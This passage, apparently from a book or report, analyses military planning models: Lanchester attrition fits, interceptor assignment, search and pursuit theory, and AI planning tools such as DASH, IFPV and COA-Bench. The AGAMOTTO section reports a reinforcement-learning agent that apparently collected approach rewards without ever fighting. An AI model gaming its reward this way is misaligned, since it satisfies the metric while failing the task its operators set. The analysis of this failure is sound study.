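A planner has to know *a* and *b* to use any of these laws, and some plans are much more sensitive to errors in these values than others. Under the square law, the force of 1,000 fighting in one body beats the 750 unless the smaller force is more than 1.78 times as effective. The plan to attack two groups of 500 fails if the enemy is more than 1.125 times as effective, so an error of 13 per cent can turn victory into defeat. The planner also has to choose the right law, since the same attack wins under the square law but loses under the linear one.

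### How well the laws fit real battles

Researchers usually test the laws with a general equation in which one side's losses equal *a* *y*<sup>*p*</sup> *x*<sup>*q*</sup>. The exponents are *p* = 1 and *q* = 0 for the square law, 1 and 1 for the linear law, and 0 and 1 for the logarithmic law. Researchers look for the values that best fit the recorded losses and report the fit as R². An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average.

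Testing Lanchester models requires daily records of both sides' strengths and losses, which few armies kept in usable form. A database on the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 provided them in 1989. In *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign* (1995), Jerome Bracken combined each side's forces into one number, counting a soldier as 1, an armoured personnel carrier as 5, a tank as 20 and an artillery piece as 40. For each of four versions of the model, he tried many combinations of rates and exponents on ten days of the campaign and kept the one with the smallest squared errors. He concluded that the linear law fitted in all four, although the exponents ranged from 0.7 to 1.3.

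Ronald Fricker reached a different conclusion in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998). He used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. According to Dinges, his results came closest to the logarithmic law.

*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) helps explain the disagreement. Many different versions of the equations fitted about equally well, so small changes in the data or method can change which one comes out best. None of the three basic laws fitted particularly well or consistently beat the others. In an earlier analysis of Kursk, the tank battle of July 1943, Turkes had obtained a best-fitting *p* of 5.7. Taken literally, this means that doubling the enemy's strength multiplies a side's losses by more than 50.

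The Kursk database covers 15 days and draws on German and Russian archives. Dinges suspected that its figures included too many troops who were not fighting, so he left out the first day, before the main fighting began, and separated the units in action each day from the rest. The linear law then explained 62 per cent of the variation in daily losses, the logarithmic law 54 per cent and the square law 29 per cent.

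Part of this improvement may be circular, because fewer units fight on quiet days, so troop numbers and losses fall together whichever law holds. In Dinges's weighted figures, the Soviet force in action ranged from about 42,000 on the day with the fewest losses to 275,000 on the day with the most, when the armies met at Prokhorovka. A planner would not know in advance how many units would fight.

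In *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004), Lucas and Dinges then divided the battle into four phases, such as the German attack on prepared defences and the later withdrawal. R² rose to about 0.8 for all three laws, according to *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010). But predicting the average loss for each phase, without any Lanchester equation, also gave about 0.8. The type of fighting explained most of the variation in losses, and the size of each side's force added little.

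| Battle and data | Quantity predicted | Square | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ardennes, weighted forces | Daily losses | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Kursk, all combat units | Daily losses | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Kursk, units in action | Daily losses | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Kursk, four phases | Daily losses | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| Iwo Jima, US troops | Troops remaining | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

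The square law's close fit to the Iwo Jima data is weaker evidence for the law than it appears. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, refitted data that J. H. Engel had used in 1954 to support the law. He predicted the number of American troops remaining each day, which changes smoothly once the landings are over, so curves of many shapes fit it closely. Nobody has daily figures for the Japanese, only a starting strength of 21,500 and a final strength near zero. When Stymfal calculated the effectiveness of the Japanese defenders day by day, it varied widely and tended to fall, although the law assumes that it is constant.

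Pincombe and colleagues looked for the cause of the poor fit at Kursk. They multiplied the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans used each day by the number of Soviet troops in action, and the result correlated closely with Soviet losses (0.89). The linear law predicts this if ammunition measures how much the Germans were shooting. But from the fourth day on, ammunition use was unrelated to the number of German soldiers, so headcount seems to have been a poor measure of firepower, even among troops who were fighting.

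They also found that the ratio of Soviet to German losses rose with the ratio of Soviet to German troops, which supports the logarithmic law and contradicts Dinges's result. One proposed explanation is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavier losses, so a side's numbers can predict its losses without causing them. Pincombe and colleagues accept that commanders do this but doubt that it explains the pattern.

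The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) states that the equations failed on both campaigns. The institute helped to build the Kursk database, and its verdict is fair for forecasting daily losses in a large battle with fixed rates. It applies less to small engagements in which everyone can see and shoot. Even the good fits used rates calculated after the battle, whereas an agent would have to estimate them beforehand. Using the equations to find plans that work under a wide range of rates and more than one law is safer than using them to forecast losses.

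### Dividing defences among incoming threats

Lanchester's equations treat fire as a continuous stream that cannot be intercepted, whereas missiles arrive in small numbers and a defender can stop some of them. If 12 missiles arrive and the defender stops 6 instead of the expected 9, then 6 get through instead of 3, so a defence that performs a third worse than expected lets in twice as many. A defender with too few interceptors also has to decide which threats to use them on.

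Let *V<sub>i</sub>* be the value of what threat *i* will destroy if it gets through, and let *p<sub>ij</sub>* be the probability that interceptor *j* stops it. If the interceptors succeed or fail independently, the expected loss is

Σ over *i* of *V<sub>i</sub>* × Π over the interceptors *j* assigned to *i* of (1 − *p<sub>ij</sub>*)

The defender wants the assignment that minimizes this total. Suppose threat A would destroy something worth 10, threat B would destroy something worth 4, and the defender has two identical interceptors.

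| Chance that an interceptor succeeds | Expected loss, both sent at A | Expected loss, one sent at each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 2.8 |

The best plan changes at an interceptor success rate of 0.6. A defender loses 0.5 more than necessary if he wrongly believes that his interceptors are good, and 1.6 more if he wrongly believes that they are poor. Errors in the values also matter, because an interceptor sent at B is wasted if B is a decoy.

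The defender also benefits from having time to see the result of the first shot before firing the second. It can fire one interceptor at A, then fire the other at B if the first succeeds or at A again if it fails. At a success rate of 0.5, this reduces the expected loss from 6.5 to 5.5.

If the interceptors are identical, the defender can find the best plan for firing them all at once by assigning them one at a time, each to the threat where it reduces the expected loss most. This greedy method can fail when the interceptors differ. Suppose threats A and B are each worth 10. Interceptor 1 stops A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.8, while interceptor 2 stops A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.1. A defender using the greedy method sends interceptor 1 at A, because that reduces the expected loss most, and then interceptor 2 at B, for a total expected loss of 10. Sending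 interceptor 1 at B and interceptor 2 at A would reduce the expected loss to 4.

Stuart Lloyd and Hans Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast way to solve many of those problems. The assignment problem is difficult because the value of each interceptor depends on which others are aimed at the same threat. The number of possible assignments doesn't explain the difficulty by itself, since linear programming can handle millions of allocations in Colonel Blotto.

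Assigning interceptors is related to a known hard problem, as a small example shows. Suppose four interceptors miss with probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/6, and two threats are equally valuable. The chance that a threat gets through is the product of the miss probabilities of the interceptors sent at it. The expected total loss is smallest when the two products are equal, as in 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. A fast general method for assigning interceptors could therefore also decide whether any list of whole numbers splits into two groups with the same product, a problem that is NP-hard.

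Approximate methods still work well. Each extra interceptor sent at a threat saves less than the one before, so the greedy method always saves at least half as much as the best plan. In the example it saved 10 out of a possible 16. A program can then swap pairs of interceptors and keep any swap that helps, which immediately finds the best plan in the example. Exact methods calculate the lowest loss that any assignment in a group could achieve and skip the group if they have already found a plan with a lower loss, much as alpha-beta pruning skips chess moves. Like the theorems about chess and equilibria, NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical ones may still be easy.

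An attacker who can see how the defender assigns interceptors may choose his threats in response. The threats are fixed in the expected-loss formula, so in that case the defender would have to solve a game.

### Searching for a hidden object

During the Second World War, the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed a theory of search for the US Navy. Its central formula concerns a searcher who moves at random in an area of size *A*. If the searcher travels a distance *L* and can detect anything within a strip of width *W*, he sweeps an area of *W* × *L*. He will cover some places several times and miss others, so he may not find his target even when *W* × *L* equals *A*.

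Divide the journey into *n* short pieces. Each has a probability of *WL*/(*nA*) of finding the object, so the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − *WL*/(*nA*))<sup>*n*</sup>. As the pieces become shorter, this approaches e<sup>−*WL*/*A*</sup>, and the probability of detection is

*P* = 1 − e<sup>−*WL*/*A*</sup>

A searcher who sweeps a total area equal to the search area finds the object 63 per cent of the time. Sweeping twice that much raises the chance to 86 per cent, and each extra hour adds less than the one before.

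Suppose a lost boat is in the northern half of a bay with probability 0.8 and in the southern half with probability 0.2. The searcher has 20 hours, and sweeping an area equal to either half takes 10. He should start in the north, where an hour's search is more likely to succeed. The chance that the boat is in the north and he has missed it after *t* hours there is 0.8 × e<sup>−*t*/10</sup>. After 13.9 hours this falls to 0.2, the probability that the boat is in the south. The two halves are then equally promising, so he should divide the remaining 6.1 hours equally between them. The best allocation is therefore about 16.9 hours in the north and 3.1 in the south, which gives a 71 per cent chance of finding the boat.

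If the searcher's equipment detects objects in a strip only half as wide as he thinks, this plan finds the boat 49 per cent of the time. Spending all 20 hours in the north would then be the best plan, but it would find the boat only 51 per cent of the time. An error in the detection rate makes the forecast much too high without making the plan much worse. An error in the location probabilities is more damaging. If the boat is really in the south with probability 0.8, the planned search finds it only 37 per cent of the time.

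A captain who is hiding his boat can cause this error deliberately. If he knows the plan, he goes south, and the searcher finds him 26 per cent of the time. If the searcher spends 10 hours in each half, the chance of finding the boat is 63 per cent wherever it hides. No other plan guarantees more, because the captain can choose his half by coin toss, which limits any plan to 63 per cent.

### Pursuit and evasion

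In Koopman's search problem, the boat does not move. In the 1950s, Rufus Isaacs at the RAND Corporation studied problems in which both sides move and react to each other continuously, which he called differential games.

In one of his examples, a guard protects a target from an intruder who runs at the same speed. Suppose the guard starts 8 km east of the intruder, and the target is 6 km east and 3 km north of the intruder. Every point on the north-south line 4 km east of the intruder is equally far from both runners. The intruder can reach any point west of this line first, but the target is east of it, where the guard can arrive first. The intruder should therefore run to the point on the line nearest the target, which is 4 km east and 3 km north of his start. The guard should run there too. Each covers 5 km, and they meet 2 km from the target.

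If the intruder runs straight for the target instead, the guard can stop him 2.24 km from it. If the guard runs towards some other point, the intruder can change course and get closer than 2 km to the target. The two courses form an equilibrium only if each runner keeps watching the other and adjusts.

Isaacs solved such games by working backwards from the end, as minimax does in chess. Let *T* be the time to capture from the current position if both sides play perfectly. The pursuer steers to make *T* fall as fast as possible and the evader steers to slow its fall, and with perfect play it falls by exactly one second per second. This condition gives an equation for *T* at every position:

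min over the pursuer's steering of max over the evader's steering of (rate of change of *T*) = −1

In a chase across an open plain, the pursuer and evader should both run straight along the line that joins them. The time to capture, *T*, is the distance between them divided by the difference in their speeds. A pursuer running at 4 km per hour takes 12 hours to catch an evader who starts 12 km ahead and runs at 3 km per hour. If the evader runs at 3.5 km per hour, the chase takes 24 hours, and if he runs at 4 km per hour, the pursuer never catches him. A pursuer who slightly underestimates the evader's speed may therefore plan a chase that takes much longer than expected or never succeeds.

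The pursuer's ability to turn can matter as much as speed. In Isaacs's best-known example, the homicidal chauffeur, a fast car that turns in wide circles chases a slow pedestrian who can change direction instantly. The pedestrian waits until the car is close and steps aside, and the driver sometimes has to drive away first to make room for a turn. If *k* is the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's, the driver can always win when the distance at which he catches the pedestrian, divided by the car's turning radius, is greater than

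√(1 − *k*²) + *k* × arcsin *k* − 1

This threshold is 0.13 for a pedestrian moving at half the car's speed and 0.19 for one moving at 0.6 of its speed. If the ratio of catching distance to turning radius is 0.15, the driver can always catch the slower pedestrian, but the faster one can evade capture indefinitely if they start from a suitable position.

Few pursuit games have such neat solutions. A computer can approximate *T* on a grid of positions, but with 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. A model of two aircraft that includes height, heading and speed has more than six variables. The basic theory also assumes that each side always sees the other. A pursuer who loses sight of the evader has to search as well as chase, and the evader can choose where to hide.

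## Course-of-action planning and decision speed

Lanchester's equations and the formula for assigning interceptors are used to evaluate existing plans. A military headquarters has to write those plans, usually against a deadline. Software developers now offer to do part of this work, and they and their military customers argue that the side that decides faster will win.

### How a staff turns a mission into orders

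The seven steps of the US Army's procedure are:

1. The headquarters receives a mission, and the commander decides how much of the available time to spend on planning.
2. In mission analysis, the staff works out what the mission requires, which forces it can use, how the terrain affects movement and what the enemy could do.
3. The staff drafts several courses of action that differ in more than detail.
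4. It wargames each one against an expected enemy plan, in rounds of action, reaction and counteraction, with an officer playing the enemy.
5. It compares the courses of action on criteria such as speed and expected losses.
6. The commander approves one, often with changes.
7. The staff writes the orders and sends them out.

Staffs often compare plans with a table of scores and weights. Suppose one plan scores 3 for speed and 1 for safety, and another scores 1 for speed and 2 for safety. With equal weights, the first wins by 4 to 3. If safety counts three times as much, the second wins by 7 to 6. This calculation doesn't include the enemy's choices, which staffs consider only in wargaming. A staff that is short of time may test each plan against only the most likely enemy plan and the most dangerous one, and a plan that survives both can still fail against a third. The convoy table avoided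 this problem by scoring each search against everything the Japanese could do, but they had only two options.

Thunderforge, a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is meant to speed up several of these steps. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it would automate many staff processes, help draft plans and run wargames of alternative courses of action. Scale AI, which leads the work, says it will connect language models to a simulation system from the defence company Anduril. The first users are the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

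*Media Monitor* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI book, gives the main performance figure for such tools: planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with results at least as good as those of control groups. The figure is hard to check because the summary attributes the test only to "a leading defense research organization" and doesn't give the number of teams. Until somebody publishes the test, the figure is best treated as a vendor's claim. It also covers only mission analysis. If that step takes a third of a staff's planning time, doing it in 36 per cent less time shortens the whole process by 12 per cent.

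Other software helps with the wargaming. The US Air Force first used its WarMatrix system in March 2026, in a two-week wargame with more than 150 people (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system*). The players played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of simulated conflict. A few months earlier, the Air Force had said it wanted simulations that run 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a computer would simulate six such days in under a minute, but people would still need most of the two weeks to decide what to do.

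### Language models that propose and simulators that test

In a common research design, a language model turns the commander's intentions into candidate plans, a simulator or an opposing agent tests them, and the system repairs or discards the ones that fail. Language models can write plausible plans but often get distances, ammunition and timing wrong, and an ordinary program can check these details.

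Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, built a system of this kind at Zhengzhou University in China. In their simulated scenario, bombers try to destroy a command centre that air defences protect, while fighters escort them. Four components produce a plan:

1. The Pathfinder proposes several routes.
2. The Analyst estimates the chance of success, the losses and the time for each route.
3. The Planner chooses among the routes and works out a timed list of actions for every aircraft.
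4. The Validator, which follows fixed rules, checks the plan against physical limits. If it finds a violation, it sends the plan back with a description of the error.

A simulator then runs the plan many times, randomly determining which shots hit. The attacker must follow its plan exactly, while the defender can react. This isolates the quality of the plan but makes the test harsher than a real operation, in which a commander could respond to surprises.

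Against a basic defender, a single language model that wrote the whole plan in one step succeeded 72 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the full system. Average losses fell from 2.28 aircraft to 1.33. Without the Pathfinder, the system succeeded only 65 per cent of the time, less often than the single model. Aircraft took longer to destroy the target in the full system than in most of the simpler versions. They took 12.2 seconds of simulated time, compared with 11.1 seconds in the version without the Analyst, which succeeded only 77 per cent of the time.

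Huang and colleagues also built a stronger defender by training a small language model on recorded simulations to predict where the aircraft would go next. The training gave extra weight to errors about the bombers. Against this defender, the full system succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for plans from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the general-purpose models. The researchers tested seven plans against three versions of the defender to see how much the special training mattered.

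| Plan | No prediction | Prediction, ordinary training | Prediction, extra weight on bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 90% | 53% |
| 2 | 66% | 80% | 53% |
| 3 | 84% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 66% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 70% | 67% |
| 6 | 74% | 60% | 60% |
| 7 | 78% | 80% | 73% |
| Average | 71% | 70% | 60% |

A planner who tested these plans only against the first defender would choose plan 3, which succeeds 84 per cent of the time. Against the strongest defender, plan 3 succeeds only 53 per cent of the time, and plan 7 would be better. A more sophisticated opponent is not always harder to beat. The defender in the middle column could predict movements, but on average it stopped no more attacks than the one that couldn't. Huang and colleagues suggest that decoys misled it.

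These results are only suggestive because the samples seem to be small. Huang and colleagues describe 100 runs per plan, but a success rate of 53.3 per cent is impossible with 100 runs and would fit 15 or 30. With 15 runs, rates of 53 and 73 per cent would mean 8 and 11 successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A language model and human experts also ranked seven plans by reading them. The experts' order differed from the simulator's only in swapping the top two plans. The language model picked the same best plan as the simulator but was less accurate about the rest. Plan 7 came last in this test but had the highest success rate against the strongest defender in the other test. These results conflict unless plan 7 was a different plan in each test.

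### A planner that met its deadline and failed its mission

A system can also search for a plan by trial and error in a simulator, without a language model. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute meant to help small-unit leaders. The prototype takes a unit's position and objective from the Army's mapping software, recreates the situation in a combat simulator and trains an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent gradually favours actions that earn rewards. Corbett set a limit of six hours, roughly the planning time of a squad or platoon, and used a single computer costing about $5,000.

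In the test, a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad in a model of a training village in California. Corbett tried five versions of the training method. Each finished training within four hours, but none produced a squad that could complete this task. In three of the five, including the standard version, the average episode ended with no enemy killed and no friendly soldier lost.

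Corbett attributes this to the agent settling too early on a mediocre route, but the rewards are another possible cause. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points plus 0.45 for each soldier, or about 9.5 points in total. Each decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points, and an episode could last 5,000 steps. If the agent decided at every step, it could earn up to 5,000 × 0.002 = 10 points by approaching slowly and never fighting. One version averaged 8.2 points without killing anyone, and approaching the enemy was the only way it could earn points without a kill. The agent may therefore have found a good way to earn points under a reward table that did not quite match the squad leader's task.

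Corbett proposes starting the agent's training from the leader's own plan and improving on it. This would eliminate most of the agent's random exploration, but he has not tested it yet.

### How much a better reply costs

The choice of opponent is the main subject of COA-Bench, a set of 50 invented scenarios that Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, use to compare planning methods. The scenarios range from intercepting ships to evacuating civilians. Each plan gets a quality score *q* between −1 and 1, which rises with its effectiveness and falls with its cost and risk. Blue's advantage is

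(*q* of Blue's plan − *q* of Red's plan + 2) / 4

so 0.5 means that the plans are equally good. Blue keeps one plan in each scenario. Red draws a number of random plans and uses the one with the highest score.

| Plans Red draws | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue's advantage | 0.516 | 0.498 | 0.490 | 0.485 | 0.479 |

Blue is slightly ahead if Red takes the first plan it draws and slightly behind if Red chooses between two. That second draw accounts for about half of the total fall in Blue's advantage. Vidra and colleagues also use a simple Lanchester-type calculation to decide the winner of each scenario. Blue wins 46 of the 50 scenarios (92 per cent) against a single random plan and 41 (82 per cent) against the best of eight.

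The policies that produced these plans were simple random samplers. The published software also includes a policy that uses a language model, but Vidra and colleagues did not test it, so the results don't measure how well language models plan.

The scoring formula also gives Red no reason to adapt its plan to Blue's. Red's quality score does not depend on what Blue does, so the same Red plan is best against every Blue plan. In the two-target game, by contrast, the attacker's best target depends on which one the defender guards. COA-Bench therefore measures what Red gains by choosing from more options, but not what a real opponent could also gain by studying Blue's plan and aiming at its weak points.

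In a further test, five Blue agents with different specialities each proposed a plan, Red agents attacked each proposal, and a judging program revised the best two. Blue's advantage rose to 0.509, but it still won only 82 per cent of the scenarios. Red drew four replies to each plan in this test, so the fairest comparison is with 0.490, which makes the improvement smaller than it first appears. The revisions reduced the damage from Red's strongest replies by only 0.002, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

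### The US Air Force's experiments

The Air Force has compared software with military planners in a series of two-week events in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Company teams and an Air Force team write planning tools while working alongside battle managers, the officers and enlisted specialists who direct aircraft during an operation. The first event was in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The Air Force claimed that the tools made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

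In the second, in July 2025, the tools matched weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", but Claude said that some of its plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

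The third event, in September 2025, produced the most quoted results. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) is the Air Force's own account of it. Six company teams and one military team built the tools, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems required complete courses of action, such as moving aircraft to a new base.

| | People | Software |
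|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% (best tool) |

Henley reports that the machines were "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid. Some reports instead give 90 per cent as the machines' share of valid plans. Henley gives no results for the other tools and no number of plans for the machines or the crews, so nobody can compare a typical tool with a typical crew.

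The event's director, Colonel John Ohlund, described further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training and put the operators under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of background, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The result is good evidence that software can handle a lot of unfamiliar data faster and more reliably than people under stress, but much weaker evidence about experienced staff working on familiar problems with their own systems.

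The Air Force judged the plans itself, counting a plan as valid if its evaluators thought it would work. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense mentions an opponent who responded to the plans. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, plans that had passed the Validator's checks still failed 39 per cent of the time against a defender who reacted, so the share of plans that are valid can be much higher than the share that succeed.

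Later events have added more steps and services, but reports on them give few figures. In May 2026, the Air Force and Space Force combined tools for three planning tasks in one experiment. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quoted no accuracy figures but reported a captain's statement that his team could complete five or six assignments in the time one had taken the week before. Ohlund told reporters that analysis of the data was still under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). After the most recent event, he said that the experimentation "focused on game theory" and presented problems without a perfect answer. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, does not explain whether this involved an opponent that adapted.

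### People against a machine opponent

A tournament at the US Marine Corps University should provide a more direct test. In *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, Harper (2026) reported in October that service members will play against software in two simulated scenarios, one with drone swarms and the other with two aircraft carrier groups. The software comes from Strategy Robot, a company founded by Tuomas Sandholm, who co-developed Libratus and Pluribus. The software uses game theory to generate and adapt its courses of action during play.

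MeriTalk's *Marine Corps' New 'Fight Club' Pits Humans Against AI* (2026) reports that the tournament will run from December 2026 to April 2027, so there are no results yet. Players must complete at least five games in each scenario, and only their five best scores in each will count. They can use a language model to analyse their past games.

These rules will make it hard to use the final standings to compare people with machines. A player who does well in one game out of four needs about 20 games to collect five good scores, and the standings will not show the other 15. But repeated play is a good way to look for weaknesses in the software. If several players discover a tactic that reliably beats it, that will be better evidence of how exploitable it is than its average score.

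### Boyd's decision cycle

The case for fast planning usually draws on John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned military theorist. Boyd described a fight as a contest between two decision cycles. Each side observes what is happening, orients by fitting the new information into its picture of the situation, decides what to do, and acts. Its action changes the situation, and the cycle begins again. A side that completes its cycles faster can act before the other has finished responding to the last change, so the slower side's decisions fit a situation that no longer exists.

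Henley states the conclusion as an "imperative": American forces must make decisions faster than any adversary. The argument requires four premises:

1. The new tools shorten the whole cycle, and not only one part of it.
2. Acting sooner leaves the enemy in a worse position.
3. The faster decisions are about as good as the slower ones.
4. The enemy cannot match the speed or make it irrelevant.

The DASH figures only partly support the claim about the whole cycle. The 400-fold gain in the second event covers only the time needed to produce plans. If an officer then spent one minute checking each of the ten plans, the job would take 10 minutes and 8 seconds, or about 61 seconds per plan. People needed 320 seconds per plan, so the gain would fall to about fivefold. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. Software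 may take over more of those steps, but it will not speed up the physical movement of ships and convoys.

Scale AI proposes removing the bottleneck by having commanders supervise the system instead of reviewing every item of data. The company adds that "speed is useless without trust". After the second DASH event, Claude said that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. Checking will probably become faster as the tools improve, but an officer who stops doing it will miss the subtle errors.

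### What an earlier decision is worth

The army of 750 that defeats two separate groups of 500 shows when acting sooner can decide a battle. Suppose the army's scouts report that the two groups will join in 12 hours, and the army needs 2 hours to march to the nearer group.

With an effectiveness of 0.1 per hour on each side, the smaller army's lead over the first group grows from 250 soldiers to 250 × e<sup>0.1*t*</sup> after *t* hours of fighting. The second group will add 500 soldiers to the enemy, so the lead must reach 500 before it arrives. This takes 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9 hours. The staff therefore has 12 − 2 − 6.9 = 3.1 hours to plan.

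A staff that takes 4 hours to plan loses the battle. One that takes 2 hours wins with about 245 soldiers left, and one that takes 8 seconds wins with 250. If the march took 6 hours, even an instant plan would come too late. Faster planning helps a lot when it lets a staff meet a deadline it would otherwise miss, but helps little in other cases. A general claim that faster planning wins therefore needs evidence that real deadlines often fall between the time machines need and the time people need.

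The enemy can also try to make speed irrelevant by keeping his groups close together, or by defending a prepared position and waiting. If he buys similar software, both sides decide faster and neither gains a lead.

### Evidence from air combat

Fast decisions help most in air combat, because pilots have to react within seconds. In August 2020, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. The winning agent, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

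The agent reacted quickly and aimed precisely, but it had advantages that a real pilot would not have. The simulator told it exactly where its opponent was, so it did not have to search or interpret unclear radar signals. It often won with head-on gun attacks, which safety rules forbid in training, partly because of the risk of collision. In Boyd's terms, the organisers had done the observing and much of the orienting for the agent, so the contest tested how well it decided and acted.

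Later trials used real aircraft. From December 2022, DARPA and the US Air Force let agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, and in September 2023 it manoeuvred at close range against an F-16 flown by a human. The officials who announced this in 2024 did not say who won. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let an agent fly a Gripen E fighter in simulated combat at long range, where pilots fight mostly with radar and missiles. The agent manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, its opponent was a real Gripen D.

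These flights show that agents trained in simulators can control real fighters, which is a considerable achievement. The flights have not produced a series of results like the 5–0 score, so they don't show how often the agents would beat good pilots in the air. They also support the premise about the quality of fast decisions only for a narrow task. An agent can practise a dogfight millions of times in a simulator because the fight is short and the laws of flight are well known, but campaign planners have no simulator of that quality.

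### Fast mistakes

The main objection to the argument from speed is that acting sooner does not help a side that misunderstands its situation. Boyd called the step of interpreting the situation orientation, and he considered it the most important part of the cycle. In the Bismarck Sea, an American staff that expected the convoy to follow the January route would have sent the main force south, and the aircraft would have been in the wrong place even if the staff had decided in eight seconds.

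Speed can also multiply errors. Suppose a right decision gains 1 and a wrong one loses 1. A slow staff that is right 90 per cent of the time gains 0.8 per decision on average. A staff that decides four times as often gains as much over the same period if it is right 60 per cent of the time, because 4 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.8. Speed can therefore compensate for a large loss of accuracy. But if the fast staff is right only 45 per cent of the time, it loses 0.4 on average in the time the slow staff takes to make one decision, and deciding faster increases the loss.

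This calculation treats each decision as independent, but software often repeats the same mistake. In the second DASH event, a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90, according to the Department of War. One flaw therefore caused more than two-thirds of the invalid recommendations. Two of the companies each produced over 6,000 recommendations in an hour. At that rate, a tool with this flaw would make the same mistake more than 1,200 times an hour. The developers could correct all of those mistakes at once if they noticed the flaw before the enemy did.

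Speed helps either side in the two-target game. At equilibrium, the attacker gains 3/4 on average. If he is fast enough to see the defender's choice and strike the other target before the guard can move, the defender does best to guard A permanently, and the attacker gains 1. If the defender is faster and can reach whichever target the attacker approaches, the attacker gains nothing.

Suppose the fast attacker always acts on his reports, but they name the wrong target with probability *e*. Against a defender who always guards A, he gains 1 when the report is right and nothing when it is wrong, for an average of 1 − *e*. If more than one report in four is wrong, he would do better to ignore them and play his equilibrium strategy. If the defender could fake every report, the attacker would gain nothing, however quickly he struck.

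## Modelling and exploiting human and machine opponents

The attacker's equilibrium strategy in the two-target game gains 0.75 on average against every defender, including a bad one. To gain more from a bad defender, the attacker has to find out how that defender plays. Opponent modelling means inferring another agent's strategy from its actions and using the result to choose one's own, roughly as defined in *RevengeBench* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing an agent's program from its behaviour.

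Suppose a defender guards A only 60 per cent of the time instead of 75. Striking A then gains 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 on average and striking B gains 0.6, so an attacker who strikes A every day gets 1.2 instead of 0.75. But he also becomes predictable, and once the defender notices and guards A permanently, the attacker gains nothing until he changes his strategy.

The attacker also needs evidence. If he has watched for 20 days and seen the guard at A on 12 of them, the obvious estimate is 60 per cent. But a defender who plays the equilibrium strategy will guard A on 12 days or fewer in about one 20-day period in ten. The attacker loses nothing by mistaking this defender for a weak one, as long as the defender doesn't adapt, because either strike gains 0.75 against him.

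A defender who is setting a trap is more dangerous. Suppose the attacker already strikes A every day. If the defender guards A 60 per cent of the time for five days as bait, he loses 5 × 0.45 = 2.25 more than he would with his equilibrium strategy. He then guards A permanently and loses 0.75 less than at equilibrium for each day the attacker fails to notice, so he recovers the extra loss after three such days.

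### Limiting the risk

The attacker can compromise by striking A more often than at equilibrium but not every time.

| Chance of striking A | Average gain if the defender guards A 60% of the time | Average gain if he always guards A |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (equilibrium) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3/4 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 |

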